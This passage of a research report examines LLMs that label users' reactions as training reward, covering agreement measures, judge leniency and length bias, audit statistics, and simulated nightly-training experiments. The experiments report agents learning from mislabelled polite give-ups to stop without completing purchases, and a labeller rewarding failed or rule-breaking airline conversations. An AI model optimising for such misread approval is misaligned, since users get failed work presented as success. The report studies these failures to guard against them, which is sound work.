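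If people disagree about what a user meant, no labeller can agree with all of them. Liu and colleagues agreed with each other at kappa 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated praise from complaint, and 0.60 when they used six finer categories. Researchers often treat such figures as a ceiling and consider a labeller that reaches them to be as good as a human.

This comparison can make a labeller look as accurate as the human annotators when it is less accurate. Suppose two annotators each read 85% of reactions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of cases. A labeller that reads 75% of reactions correctly will therefore match the true labels about as often as the annotators match each other.

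*WildFeedback* compares the experts' labels with each other, but it compares GPT-4o's labels with the set the experts agreed on after discussion. A single expert would probably have matched that agreed set more closely than another expert's first attempt. The kappas on dissatisfaction, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for the experts, therefore don't show that GPT-4o identifies dissatisfaction almost as well as the experts do. The sentiment test, where people agreed with each other at only 0.86, needs similar caution. An average of ten ratings is steadier than one person's rating, so a good model can match it more closely than people match each other.

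Low agreement can also mean that the question is badly defined. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with chatbots change over time, two annotators judged whether WildChat conversations had completed the user's task. They agreed on 62% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.25. Most of their disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as a user saying "Hi" and the chatbot asking how it could help. A rule for those cases would have raised the annotators' agreement with each other, and so the highest agreement a model could reach with them, even if neither the model nor the annotators had improved.

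### LLM judges as a source of reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human raters with an LLM judge, so it depends on the judge preferring roughly what the raters would. Much of the early support came from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff's summary, GPT-4 agreed with people on writing and role-play about as often as people agreed with each other, but it agreed less on mathematics and reasoning, where it made verifiable mistakes. Later studies had mixed results on whether judges match people, and in some of them judges did worse than people when given long or complex instructions.

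In more recent comparisons, the judge estimates what a particular user would prefer. The judges in *WildFeedback* compared two answers using a checklist of preferences taken from the user's own comments. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, ignoring whether the task succeeded. The table also includes the labels for completed tasks from *Adopt ≠ Adapt*.

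| Judgement | Judge with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer, using a checklist (*WildFeedback*) | 57% (kappa 0.37) | 63% (kappa 0.44) |
| More satisfying system, ties allowed (*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*) | 59% (kappa 0.34) | 47% (kappa 0.19) |
| The same, without ties | 76% (kappa 0.53) | 65% (kappa 0.30) |
| Whether the task was completed (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*) | 52% and 39% (kappa 0.29 and 0.12) | 62% (kappa 0.25) |

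The judges of satisfaction agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, probably because the judges were more consistent. Agreement between the two judges was also a useful sign that a case was easy. They gave the same verdict on 74% of the pairs, and when ties were left out, people agreed with that shared verdict 83% of the time. A developer could therefore have people check the cases where two judges disagree.

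*Mind the Goal* (2025), a study of business chatbots, reports higher agreement for a panel of language models that labelled conversations using detailed written rules. People agreed with all of the panel's labels in about 75% of cases. In 13% of conversations, they disagreed with the panel about where the user's goals began and ended or about the quality of the turns.

In all of these comparisons, the human raters were outsiders who had to guess what the user wanted. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the users' own ratings instead. Ninety people scored 6,474 answers from 1 to 5 during tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift. Judges based on Qwen3-8B predicted these scores poorly, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large misses more) of 0.08 to 0.20. Reusing a score that the same user had given in a similar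 earlier situation reached 0.30.

The best version gave the judge a summary of the user's past likes and dislikes, then adjusted the judge's scores to the user's usual range. It reached 0.36 with Qwen3-8B, and 0.42 with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini in a test on 20 of the users. The participants were mostly Chinese students, and other groups may be easier or harder to predict.

These judges saw the answer but not the user's reply, so the results don't measure how well a model interprets reactions. They do strengthen the argument for using reactions, because much of what satisfies a user depends on tastes that a judge can't see in the answer. A reply such as "too long, just give me the list" provides that missing information.

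### Whether agreement predicts the trained model

Developers care about agreement because they hope better labels will produce a better model. The tangram experiment comes closest to testing this directly. Chen and colleagues trained the same learner on labels from two versions of the same labeller, one of which could answer "neutral". That version's labels were cleaner, but they did not produce a better model.

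Mixtral's labels can't settle the question, because random conversations from the same collection improved the learner nearly as much as the praised ones.

However, a few labels can have a large effect on the reward model. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on complaints about justified refusals. The change was too small to show up in most measures of agreement, but the reward model became far better at recognising requests it should refuse. The corrected labels matched human readings of the reactions slightly less often, because the users really had been dissatisfied.

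Overall agreement also doesn't show whether a labeller's mistakes are false positives or false negatives. For example, two labellers that each misread 50 of 1,000 reactions are both 95% accurate. If 100 of the reactions are approving, a labeller that makes only false positives passes on 150 outputs for filtered fine-tuning, and a third of them are failures. A labeller that makes only false negatives passes on 50 outputs, all of them good.

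In a second test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models check answers to hard questions against an answer key. Average accuracy was 96.5%, though the reference labels came partly from the models' own majority vote. Between models with about the same accuracy, the share of errors that were false positives differed by up to 56 percentage points.

Agreement with human readers helps find a labeller that misunderstands people, but it doesn't help choose between two reasonably good ones. To make that choice, a developer needs each labeller's error rates and number of usable labels, and preferably a small training run with each.

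### Checking a labeller on 100 reactions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

A basic audit takes only a few hours. The developer draws reactions at random from the data the model will label and has two people label them. They work without seeing the model's labels, since reviewers who see a label first may accept it. They should see the same text as the model and follow the same definitions. How often the two people agree shows how clear the question is, and once they have settled their differences, their labels become the reference.

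The example from the start of this report, in which people marked 20 of 100 reactions positive, shows how much such an audit can establish. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which works better on small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
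| Precision | 15 of 25 | 60% | 41% to 77% |
| Recall | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 80 | 12.5% | 7% to 21% |

Raw agreement has the narrowest range but is the least useful of the four measures. Precision could be from 41% to 77%, because it depends on only 25 reactions. An audit of 100 reactions is large enough to reveal a very bad labeller but too small to show that one prompt is five points better than another.

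Peng and colleagues added about 12,310 positive examples by assuming that a neutral message close to praise on the same topic also reflected a good answer. They checked 20 of these cases, and 18 (90%) supported the assumption. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

Random samples also work badly when approval is rare. If 1% of follow-up messages are positive, as in WildChat, 100 random messages will contain about one. Sampling separately from each of the labeller's categories works better. Suppose a labeller marks 300 of 10,000 reactions positive, and people check 100 of those and 100 of the rest. If 80 of the first 100 are positive, precision is 80%. If 2 of the second 100 are also positive, the labeller has missed positives in about 2% of the remaining 9,700 reactions, or 194. It has found about 240 of 434 positives, a recall of 55%.

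This recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just two missed reactions. The true rate of misses could be between about 0.6% and 7%, which would put recall between 26% and 82%. To estimate recall more precisely, developers would have to check many more of the reactions that the labeller did not mark positive.

Calculating overall agreement from a sample drawn this way also requires weighting it back to the real proportions. In the example, the labeller is right on 178 of the 200 checked reactions, or 89%, but on about 97% of the full 10,000. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, reweighting raised the language model's estimated agreement from 52% to 72% with one annotator and from 39% to 81% with the other, because the conversations that were easy for it to label were much more common in the full collection than in the sample.

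### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Once people have measured a labeller's errors, they can correct the totals it produces. If θ is the true share of positive reactions, the share q that the labeller marks positive is

q = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · FPR

where TPR is the true-positive rate, another name for recall, and FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

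θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the labeller from the audit of 100 then labels 100,000 reactions and marks 20% of them positive. Its recall is 75% and its false-positive rate is 12.5%, so the corrected share of positive reactions is (0.20 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125), or 12%. Without the correction, a developer would overestimate users' approval by two-thirds.

The 100,000 machine labels make q very precise, but the error rates are still estimated from 100 reactions. If the false-positive rate is really 7%, the corrected share is about 19%. If it is 21%, the formula gives a negative number, so all the positive labels could be mistakes.

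*Prediction-powered inference* instead takes the labeller's average over the large set and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels in the small one. In the audit, people marked 20% positive and the labeller 25%, so the correction is −5 points. The labeller marked 20% of the large set positive, which gives a corrected estimate of 15%, give or take 7.5 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of about 7.8 points, so this labeller adds almost nothing. Machine labels must be fairly accurate to add much to a small human sample. If this labeller had made 5 errors instead of 15, the margin would shrink to about 4.4 points.

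Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true share and both error rates together, choosing the values that best fit all the human and machine labels. They restrict each error rate to a range that the human labels make plausible, which prevents unrealistic estimates when there are few human labels. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude the true rate and bias the result. In their tests, which estimated how often a language model fails, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version with separate error rates for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

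All of these corrections assume that the labeller makes errors at the same rate in the audit as in the full data. This assumption fails for *WildFeedback*. In the 50 audited conversations, GPT-4o wrongly labelled about 5% of the messages without satisfaction as expressing it. At that rate, it would have produced about 30,000 false positives in the full collection of 628,467 messages, but it labelled only 8,186 messages as expressing satisfaction. The Rogan–Gladen formula therefore estimates that about −5% of messages express satisfaction, which is impossible. The audited conversations were more than twice as long as average and contained far more feedback, so their error rates don't apply to the rest.

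Correcting a total also doesn't reveal which labels are wrong. A developer who learns that 12% of reactions are positive, not 20%, has a better measure of the product, but each output keeps its original reward. To improve individual labels, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combines the verdicts of many judges into a probability for each case. It uses a set of cases with known answers to decide how much weight to give each judge. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the method can reverse its votes.

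On RewardBench 2, a collection of answers for testing reward models, the log loss (a penalty for misplaced confidence) was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with only the five most accurate. The tests compared pairs of answers, so it is still unclear how well this works for users' reactions. If it works well, a developer could give smaller rewards to outputs whose labels are uncertain, or leave them unlabelled.

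An audit also goes out of date, because people ask for different things and complain about different faults as the learner improves. Chen and colleagues repeated their check after every round of training and found that the labeller's accuracy stayed about the same. But their players always had the same task. A product whose users keep finding new uses for it needs fresh human labels more often.

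## Where labelling errors come from: instructions, context and bias

Many labelling errors start with the instructions, because developers have to decide what counts as approval before the model reads anything. Reasonable people disagree about whether "make it shorter" is a complaint, and the labeller applies whatever rule its developers wrote.

### Three sets of rules

For the tangram game, Chen and colleagues wrote a short prompt for labelling the speaker's last message as positive or negative feedback, with a one-word answer. They describe negative feedback as corrections, words such as "no", "not", "undo" and "don't", and a generally negative tone. Positive feedback includes "good", "yes", "correct" and "okay", or moving on to the next stage. They instruct the labeller to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral, which makes sense for the version with no neutral option.

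Those last two rules can conflict. A player who is happy with a move often just describes the next figure, which counts as moving on but sounds neutral. This may be why the labeller marked a fair number of satisfactory moves as negative. Its tendency to label moves negative probably also kept false positives rare, which suited a system that learned best from positive labels alone.

The prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote for OpenClaw-RL is longer. Thanks and moving on score 1, and every request for a change scores −1, with typical complaints listed, such as "try again", "change X to Y" and "no, I meant". An unrelated follow-up that neither confirms nor denies success scores 0. The labeller must first decide whether the reply shows progress, asks for a change or is ambiguous. The rules overlap here too, because a user who brings up a new subject may be satisfied or may have given up.

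In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) label feedback by keywords instead of using a language model. Their assistant keeps notes on each user's preferences, and the reward adjusts which notes it retrieves without changing the language model. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" in the user's next message contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" contribute up to +1. The program shrinks the reward if the message is about something very different from the previous one.

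Hao and colleagues replayed their logs of simulated users under altered rules. Removing half of the negative words changed nothing. Adding unsuitable negative words roughly doubled the size of the learned preference vectors and turned them in a very different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.18 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction). False alarms therefore did much more damage than missed complaints, although the simulated users may hardly ever have written the removed words.

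### Five reactions under each set of rules

The table applies the three sets of rules to five reactions. An asterisk marks a label inferred from rules that don't directly settle the case.

| Reaction | Tangram game, two labels | OpenClaw-RL | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect" | Positive* | 1* | Positive if the word is on the list, otherwise 0* |
| "Great, now add a chart" | Positive* | 1 or −1* | Positive if "great" is on the list, otherwise 0* |
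| "Make it shorter" | Negative* | −1 | 0* |
| An unrelated new request | Positive or negative* | 0 | 0* |
| "I guess that'll do" | Negative* | 0 or 1* | 0* |

A reply such as "Great, now add a chart" is hard for OpenClaw-RL to label because the user both approves of the work and asks for an addition. If the labeller treats the addition as a change request, it scores the answer −1, even if the user had never mentioned a chart. A user who builds a report in five steps could produce four negative labels this way, even though the agent did each step well.

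The right label for "make it shorter" depends on the purpose of training. In OpenClaw-RL's tests, every simulated user had a fixed preference that their first message didn't mention, so a change request nearly always revealed something the agent was supposed to learn. A general assistant has less to learn from the same request, because another user might have liked the longer answer. The keyword rule would probably miss the request.

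"I guess that'll do" is acceptance without enthusiasm. Kongsilp's shopping agent gave such reactions half the weight of praise, but a labeller with only two labels has to treat them as full approval or as a complaint.

A more capable model would not remove these differences, because even a perfect reader would give "make it shorter" a different reward under the keyword rule than under OpenClaw-RL's rule. Developers who check the labels against human readings can also miss the problem if the human readers use the same rule.

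### How the prompt changes the errors

Instructions can affect how accurately a model labels real reactions. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a new prompt for sorting messages into praise, complaints and no feedback, its accuracy on whole conversations rose from 30% to 55%.

But the results for praise alone got worse. GPT-4o-mini found all of the praise with the earlier prompt and 32% of it with the new one, and the share of its praise labels that were correct fell from 70% to 26%. Praise was rare, so a handful of messages could account for much of the drop, and on isolated messages the two prompts did about equally well on praise. Still, filtered fine-tuning uses only the positive labels, so a developer who picked the prompt with the higher overall accuracy could have got worse training data.

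Examples in a prompt can also introduce a bias. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had an LLM judge decide whether a model's answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. With the answers fixed, they changed the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. In one of the two datasets, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 86% when three of the four examples were acceptances, and 58%, almost the same as people, when three were rejections. In the other dataset, people accepted 63.5%. Examples that were mostly acceptances raised the judge's rate to 83%, and examples that were mostly rejections again had almost no effect.

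Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept, so examples of acceptance strengthened that tendency, while examples of rejection first had to overcome it. Their evidence is limited in places, because the judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and only one set of examples contained mostly acceptances. That set also had a different mix of question types, although a simpler test with a single example found an effect in the same direction. Nobody has run this experiment on reactions, but a labelling prompt with more examples of praise than of complaints could plausibly have the same effect, and balancing the examples takes little effort.

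Newer models seem less sensitive to phrasing, at least in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment test. But that test had an agreed question, how positive a sentence sounds, while the rules for labelling feedback like "make it shorter" change what the labeller is asked to judge.

### What the labeller sees

The same rules can produce different labels depending on what else is in the prompt. A labeller given only the reaction can recognise its tone but has to guess what "still wrong" refers to. If the labeller is also given the work, as in OpenClaw-RL, its own assessment of the work may influence the label. Chen and colleagues gave their labeller only part of this context, showing it each move as a code, such as "Deselect F select G", but not the figures.

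Labels also depend on the question in the prompt. In the tangram game, the labeller decides whether a message is positive or negative feedback. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether the output fulfilled the user's intent, which could lead the labeller to judge the output itself.

Suppose a user answers "ok" to a program with an obvious bug. A labeller that reads only the user's reply would mark this positive, while one that also sees the program might notice the bug and mark it negative. The negative label would be right about the program, but it would reflect the labeller's judgement, not the user's. The same labeller might also reward a neatly formatted answer that the user accepted only grudgingly. It would then be acting partly as an LLM judge, and its own preferences could enter the reward.

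Developers can test whether the quality of an output affects how a language model labels a person's reaction to it. They keep the reaction fixed, such as a plain "ok", and replace the output with a better or worse one. If the label changes, it reflects the model's assessment of the output as well as the person's reaction.

OpenClaw-RL's prompt also leaves out the user's original request. Its rules treat a restated request as a complaint, but the labeller has to infer the original request from the agent's output to tell whether the user's reply restates it. This is hardest when the agent misunderstood the user, which is also when users are most likely to restate their request.

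Showing labellers the whole conversation is not always best. *Context Does Matter* (2024) varied how much of a dialogue crowdworkers saw before they rated a system's responses. They agreed more about relevance when they saw all of it, but they agreed well about usefulness when they saw only part. An automatically generated statement of what the user needed improved agreement on both, without the full dialogue. The crowdworkers were rating the system's responses rather than users' reactions to them, and their agreement doesn't show that the ratings were correct. Still, a one-line summary of the user's request would be easy to add to a labelling prompt.

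A model may also fail to use the context it has, as Wang and colleagues found with silent conflicts between a user's requests.

### Mixed reactions and reactions to earlier turns

A single label is adequate only if a reaction has one meaning and one target. Liu and colleagues found that 5 of the 443 messages they annotated belonged to more than one category. In one of them, the user called an answer good and asked the model to continue from step 17. Liu and colleagues kept one label per message by ranking the kinds of complaint, with corrections first. This ranking doesn't cover the step 17 message, because they assumed that praise and complaints never occur together. Hao and colleagues' keyword rule would probably score that message as positive because "continue" is on the positive list, although the user may have asked the model to continue because the answer stopped too early.

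Mixed reactions made up only about 1% of messages, but that share depends on how complaints are defined. If every change request counts as negative, as in OpenClaw-RL, then "great, now add a chart" is also mixed, and people often write such messages.

Other reactions concern an earlier turn. Liu and colleagues assumed that feedback is about the latest response, but acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an older one. In the tangram game, frustrated players sometimes wrote "Deselect everything". This rejects a whole series of moves, but the negative label goes to the last one, which may have been correct. OpenClaw-RL also attaches each reply to the turn just before it and shows the labeller only that turn's output. If the user complains about a mistake from three turns ago, the labeller may label the latest answer negative instead.

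### Sarcasm, language and culture

Sarcasm reverses the meaning of the words, and often only the context reveals it. "Perfect" is praise for a program that works but probably a complaint about one that has just deleted the user's files. A labeller that sees neither the output nor its effects can't tell which is meant. None of the three sets of rules mentions sarcasm, and none of the labelling tests described earlier reports how well the models handled it.

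Ordinary speech can also cause labelling errors. The prompt used by Chen and colleagues lists "not" as a typical sign of negative feedback, but "not bad" is praise, and from some speakers high praise. A good language model will usually still label it as positive, but a program that matches single words will not. A program using an English word list would also miss a reaction written in Chinese.

People differ in how readily they complain. Someone who finds open criticism rude may thank the agent and give up, while someone used to blunt speech may write "wrong" about a small slip in an otherwise useful answer. A labeller that takes both literally will overestimate the first person's satisfaction and underestimate the second's. If such habits vary between countries or age groups, the trained agent will match some groups' wishes more closely than others'.

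The existing tests can't show how large these effects are, because the reactions they used came mostly from English speakers. Chen and colleagues recruited players in mostly English-speaking places, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed conversations in other languages from their hand-annotated sample. A developer with users in many countries would need a separate audit for each major language.

### Inconsistency across repeated runs

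Most controlled research on inconsistency and bias concerns LLM judges, so it applies to labellers only by analogy. The closest evidence on inconsistency comes from research on reviews, which resemble reactions. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) describes a case study in which repeating a query about a text's sentiment could produce a significantly different answer. In a second case study, the model labelled some reviews negative despite giving them fairly high sentiment scores.

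*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how consistently language models judge the same text by running three models three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the models compared pairs of conversations, even the most consistent one, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On the simpler task of deciding whether a summary agreed with its source, Qwen3-32B's agreement with itself was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, while Llama 3.1's was only 0.33.

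Developers can remove this variation by making the model always choose its most likely answer. That made the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen3's accuracy was 79.2% with this setting and averaged 79.4% without it, and the other two models were also slightly less accurate with it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. A labeller that marks every "make it shorter" as negative is perfectly consistent, even if the rule is a bad one.

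### Leniency

LLM judges tend to approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on students' faulty Python programs. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

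The problem would be easier to see with a weaker learner. If half of its outputs were failures, a judge with these rates would accept 48 of every 50 good outputs and about 37 of every 50 bad ones, so more than 40% of the examples chosen for filtered fine-tuning would be failures.

*OSReward* (2026) found the same tendency in judges that check whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted work about three times as often as they wrongly rejected it. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task, though a few judges, including GPT-5.2, were fairly strict overall.

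Nobody has established that models are equally lenient when they read reactions. The tangram labeller was more often too harsh than too lenient, probably because its instructions were to lean towards negative. On *WildFeedback*, GPT-4o missed dissatisfaction more often than satisfaction, which could be leniency, but it often missed both. Instructions can evidently outweigh a model's tendency to approve, at least when the model is judging a person's reaction instead of the work.

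### Preferences for longer answers and for a model's own

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that LLM judges favour longer answers more than people do and also favour their own outputs. The length bias is smaller in stronger models but still present. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded answers with a harmless stock passage. On a measure where 0 means no effect, the resulting bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

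These results also come from models acting as judges. The biases matter mainly for systems such as OpenClaw-RL, whose labeller sees the output, because a labeller that never sees it can't favour long answers or recognise its own style. In OpenClaw-RL's tests on personal agents, the labeller and the learner were also the same model, Qwen3-4B, which makes a preference for its own outputs most likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced the labeller with the larger Qwen3-8B, the agent learned about equally fast. This is mildly reassuring, but the two models come from the same family and may share preferences.

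*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including one towards emotional tone, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several. A judge can in principle ignore tone, but a labeller has to use it as evidence and still recognise that "thank you so much for trying, but this isn't what I asked for" is a complaint.

### What majority voting can repair

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to run the labeller several times and keep the majority answer, but this helps only when the labeller is usually right. If a labeller reads a certain reaction correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent between runs, the majority of three runs will be correct with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. But if a sarcastic "perfect" misleads the labeller 80% of the time, then by the same calculation the majority will be wrong about 90% of the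 time.

In practice, the gains are small. For Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges, a majority of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 3 percentage points over a single run. The reason is that a model tends to repeat its errors. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a set of n votes is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes always fail together. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.7 between repeated votes by the same MiniMax judge and about 0.95 for the Qwen3 judges. By this formula, five votes from the MiniMax judge are worth about 1.3 independent votes, and five from a Qwen3 judge are worth barely more than one.

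Using different models helps more, but different models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) combined five open models with two prompts each to get ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

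A more varied panel does not always do better. On the same test, those three models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a more varied panel of 11 judges reached 91.5%. On a second dataset, the varied panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the whole panel, because the weaker judges mostly repeated each other's errors and outvoted it.

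These correlations come from judging outputs, and they could be higher or lower for judging reactions. But if every labeller gets the same instructions, a bad rule will affect all the votes equally. If the prompt defines every change request as negative, ten models that follow it will all label "great, now add a chart" as negative.

If the shared error is leniency, developers can require more than a majority to accept an item. In Jain and colleagues' study, a simple majority of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9% and still kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. Developers could similarly train on an output only if very few votes label the reaction negative. A veto still requires some correct votes, and every vote on the loafers customer's "perfectly fine" might wrongly be positive.

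## When people praise work that failed

More votes and clearer instructions can help a labeller work out what people meant, but they can't correct people's mistakes about the work. A customer may write "perfect, thank you" because they want to end an awkward conversation, because a failed booking looks confirmed, or because the agent flattered them. A labeller that understood every word would still label these messages positive, and training would encourage whatever the agent had done.

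When someone politely hints that the work failed, the labeller may miss the hint and misread the reaction. If the person hides their disappointment completely, the reaction itself can be misleading. Kongsilp's experiments, published in November 2026, show what happens to an agent that keeps training on such reactions. The earlier examples of the loafers and the botched bookings came from these experiments.

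### An agent that trains every night

Kongsilp used Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each agent attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night, training updated a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, using only the attempts accepted as good. The agent used the updated adapter the next day, so a bad update also worsened the attempts available for the next night's training. Kongsilp ran 127 agents this way, most for 14 to 60 simulated days.

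Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent reads a request, searches, and has 15 steps to buy something. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent's purchases match 50 requests kept out of training. The smaller model started at about 13, because it usually ran out of steps before buying anything. Agents trained on attempts selected by their true outcome reached about 62 within a week and stayed there. They had mainly learned to finish a purchase. The share of exam requests on which they bought something rose from 19% to 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before.

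A deployed agent rarely has access to the true outcome. When the agent judged its own attempts, its score averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. Also giving it the customer's words didn't prevent the decline, and five agents that trained this way for a year ended with an average score of 5. Kongsilp therefore tried a separate labeller, a second 0.6-billion-parameter model that stays frozen while the agent trains. It gives one of two positive scores, one of two negative scores, or no label.

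Kongsilp also tested a fixed rule that could not mislabel reactions, because it took their meaning directly from the simulation. The simulated customers in this test always knew the outcome and said "perfect" only about purchases that were exactly right. Every positive label was therefore correct, yet the five agents averaged only 41.6 after 14 days. Three reached 54 to 61, and two hardly improved. Clear approval was so scarce that no agent received more than seven training examples, while agents trained on true outcomes typically got about 250.

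### Three versions of the labeller

The first version learned mostly from the WildChat reactions that Peng and colleagues had graded for satisfaction. On reactions held back from its training, it gave a label 66% of the time, and 94% of those labels were correctly positive or negative. It still labelled "I guess that'll do" as full praise. This caused no problems in its first test, because the simulated customers used one plain sentence for each outcome, none of them grudging.

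For the second version, Kongsilp used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher. The teacher labelled reactions from six public datasets and about 4,700 difficult ones it had written itself, and Kongsilp trained the labeller to reproduce those labels. On reactions held back from training, the labeller abstained 70% of the time and agreed with the teacher on 92% of the rest. It labelled as positive 2.9% of the reactions that the teacher had labelled negative. That rate rose to 8.1% on booking and ordering tasks when Kongsilp left those tasks out of training.

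Kongsilp then made the customers more realistic. If the agent bought nothing, the customer gave up politely half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. Three of the five agents collapsed after the first night. Each had trained on one to three polite give-ups that the labeller had mislabelled as success, and had learned to stop without buying. Nearly all of their later attempts failed, and more polite goodbyes ended up in their training data. In the end, at least 96% of that data was failed work, and none of the three agents recovered.

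In the third version, the labeller first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count as clear verdicts, so the agent learns nothing from them. Kongsilp tested the old and new versions on the same 2,622 reactions recorded in the earlier runs. The share of give-ups and polite complaints labelled as success fell from 15.8% with the old version to 1.0% with the new one. But the new version also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances compared with 70% for the old one.

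That comparison favours the third version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second fail. Its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the loafers customer's message.

| What chose the training examples | Simulated customers | Average score, day 14 | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller, first version | Plain | 39.7 | One at 6, four at 34–59 |
| Labeller, second version | Realistic | 22.5 | Three at 0–3, two at 55 and 57 |
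| Labeller, third version | Realistic | 45.1 | One at 0, four at 53–60 |
| True outcome | Either | 62–63 | All at 60–63 |

The one run that collapsed under the third version had trained on a single polite give-up on its first night. The other four were close to the agents trained on true outcomes after two weeks, but had fallen to 36–44 by day 30 and to 9–22 by day 60, no better than agents that judged themselves. The agents trained on true outcomes were still at 62.

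Failed work can't easily explain this slow decline, since it made up only 2–10% of what the four agents trained on. But the agents had few examples to learn from, about two a day compared with about 20 a day from true outcomes, because the labeller accepted only 10–13% of their real successes. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing an agent that gets only two true successes a day.

Repetition may have contributed by making the agent overfit to a few old purchases. Each night's training reuses up to about 40 or 50 recent attempts. With two new attempts a day, each attempt stays in the training data for about three weeks. With 20 a day, it would stay for two or three days.

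A larger labeller wouldn't necessarily be much better at recognising disapproval in polite reactions. Even with the third version's guide, Qwen3-32B labelled about half of the sarcastic reactions and about half of the politely unhappy ones as approval. It made the same mistake with 16% of the messages that warmly thanked the agent for trying. Qwen3-32B had written all of these reactions itself, so some of the sarcasm may have been too weak for a person to notice either. Newer models may do better.

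### Customers who could not see the result

The shop's customers always knew whether a purchase was right, but in the τ²-bench test, Gemini 3 Flash played customers who could not check the agent's work. Kongsilp's agents practised on airline and retail customers, and the evaluation added a third domain, telecom.

Before any training, the third labeller read the endings of 292 conversations. It marked 34 as positive, and 20 of those followed failed tasks. In the retail tasks its labels were still informative, as it gave positive labels after 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures. In the airline tasks it gave them after only 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Kongsilp notes that the correct response to some airline requests is to refuse them. This may explain the reversal, because customers have little reason to thank an agent that refuses and may well thank one that breaks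 the rules for them.

During training, only 20% of the conversations that the labeller accepted had succeeded. The share was the same for the larger agents (47 of 232) and the smaller ones (42 of 212). One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect, and the labeller gave the conversation the top score with a confidence of 0.99.

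The table shows the share of exam tasks that the larger agents completed before and after 30 days, averaged over three runs.

| What chose the training examples | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| Labeller | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |

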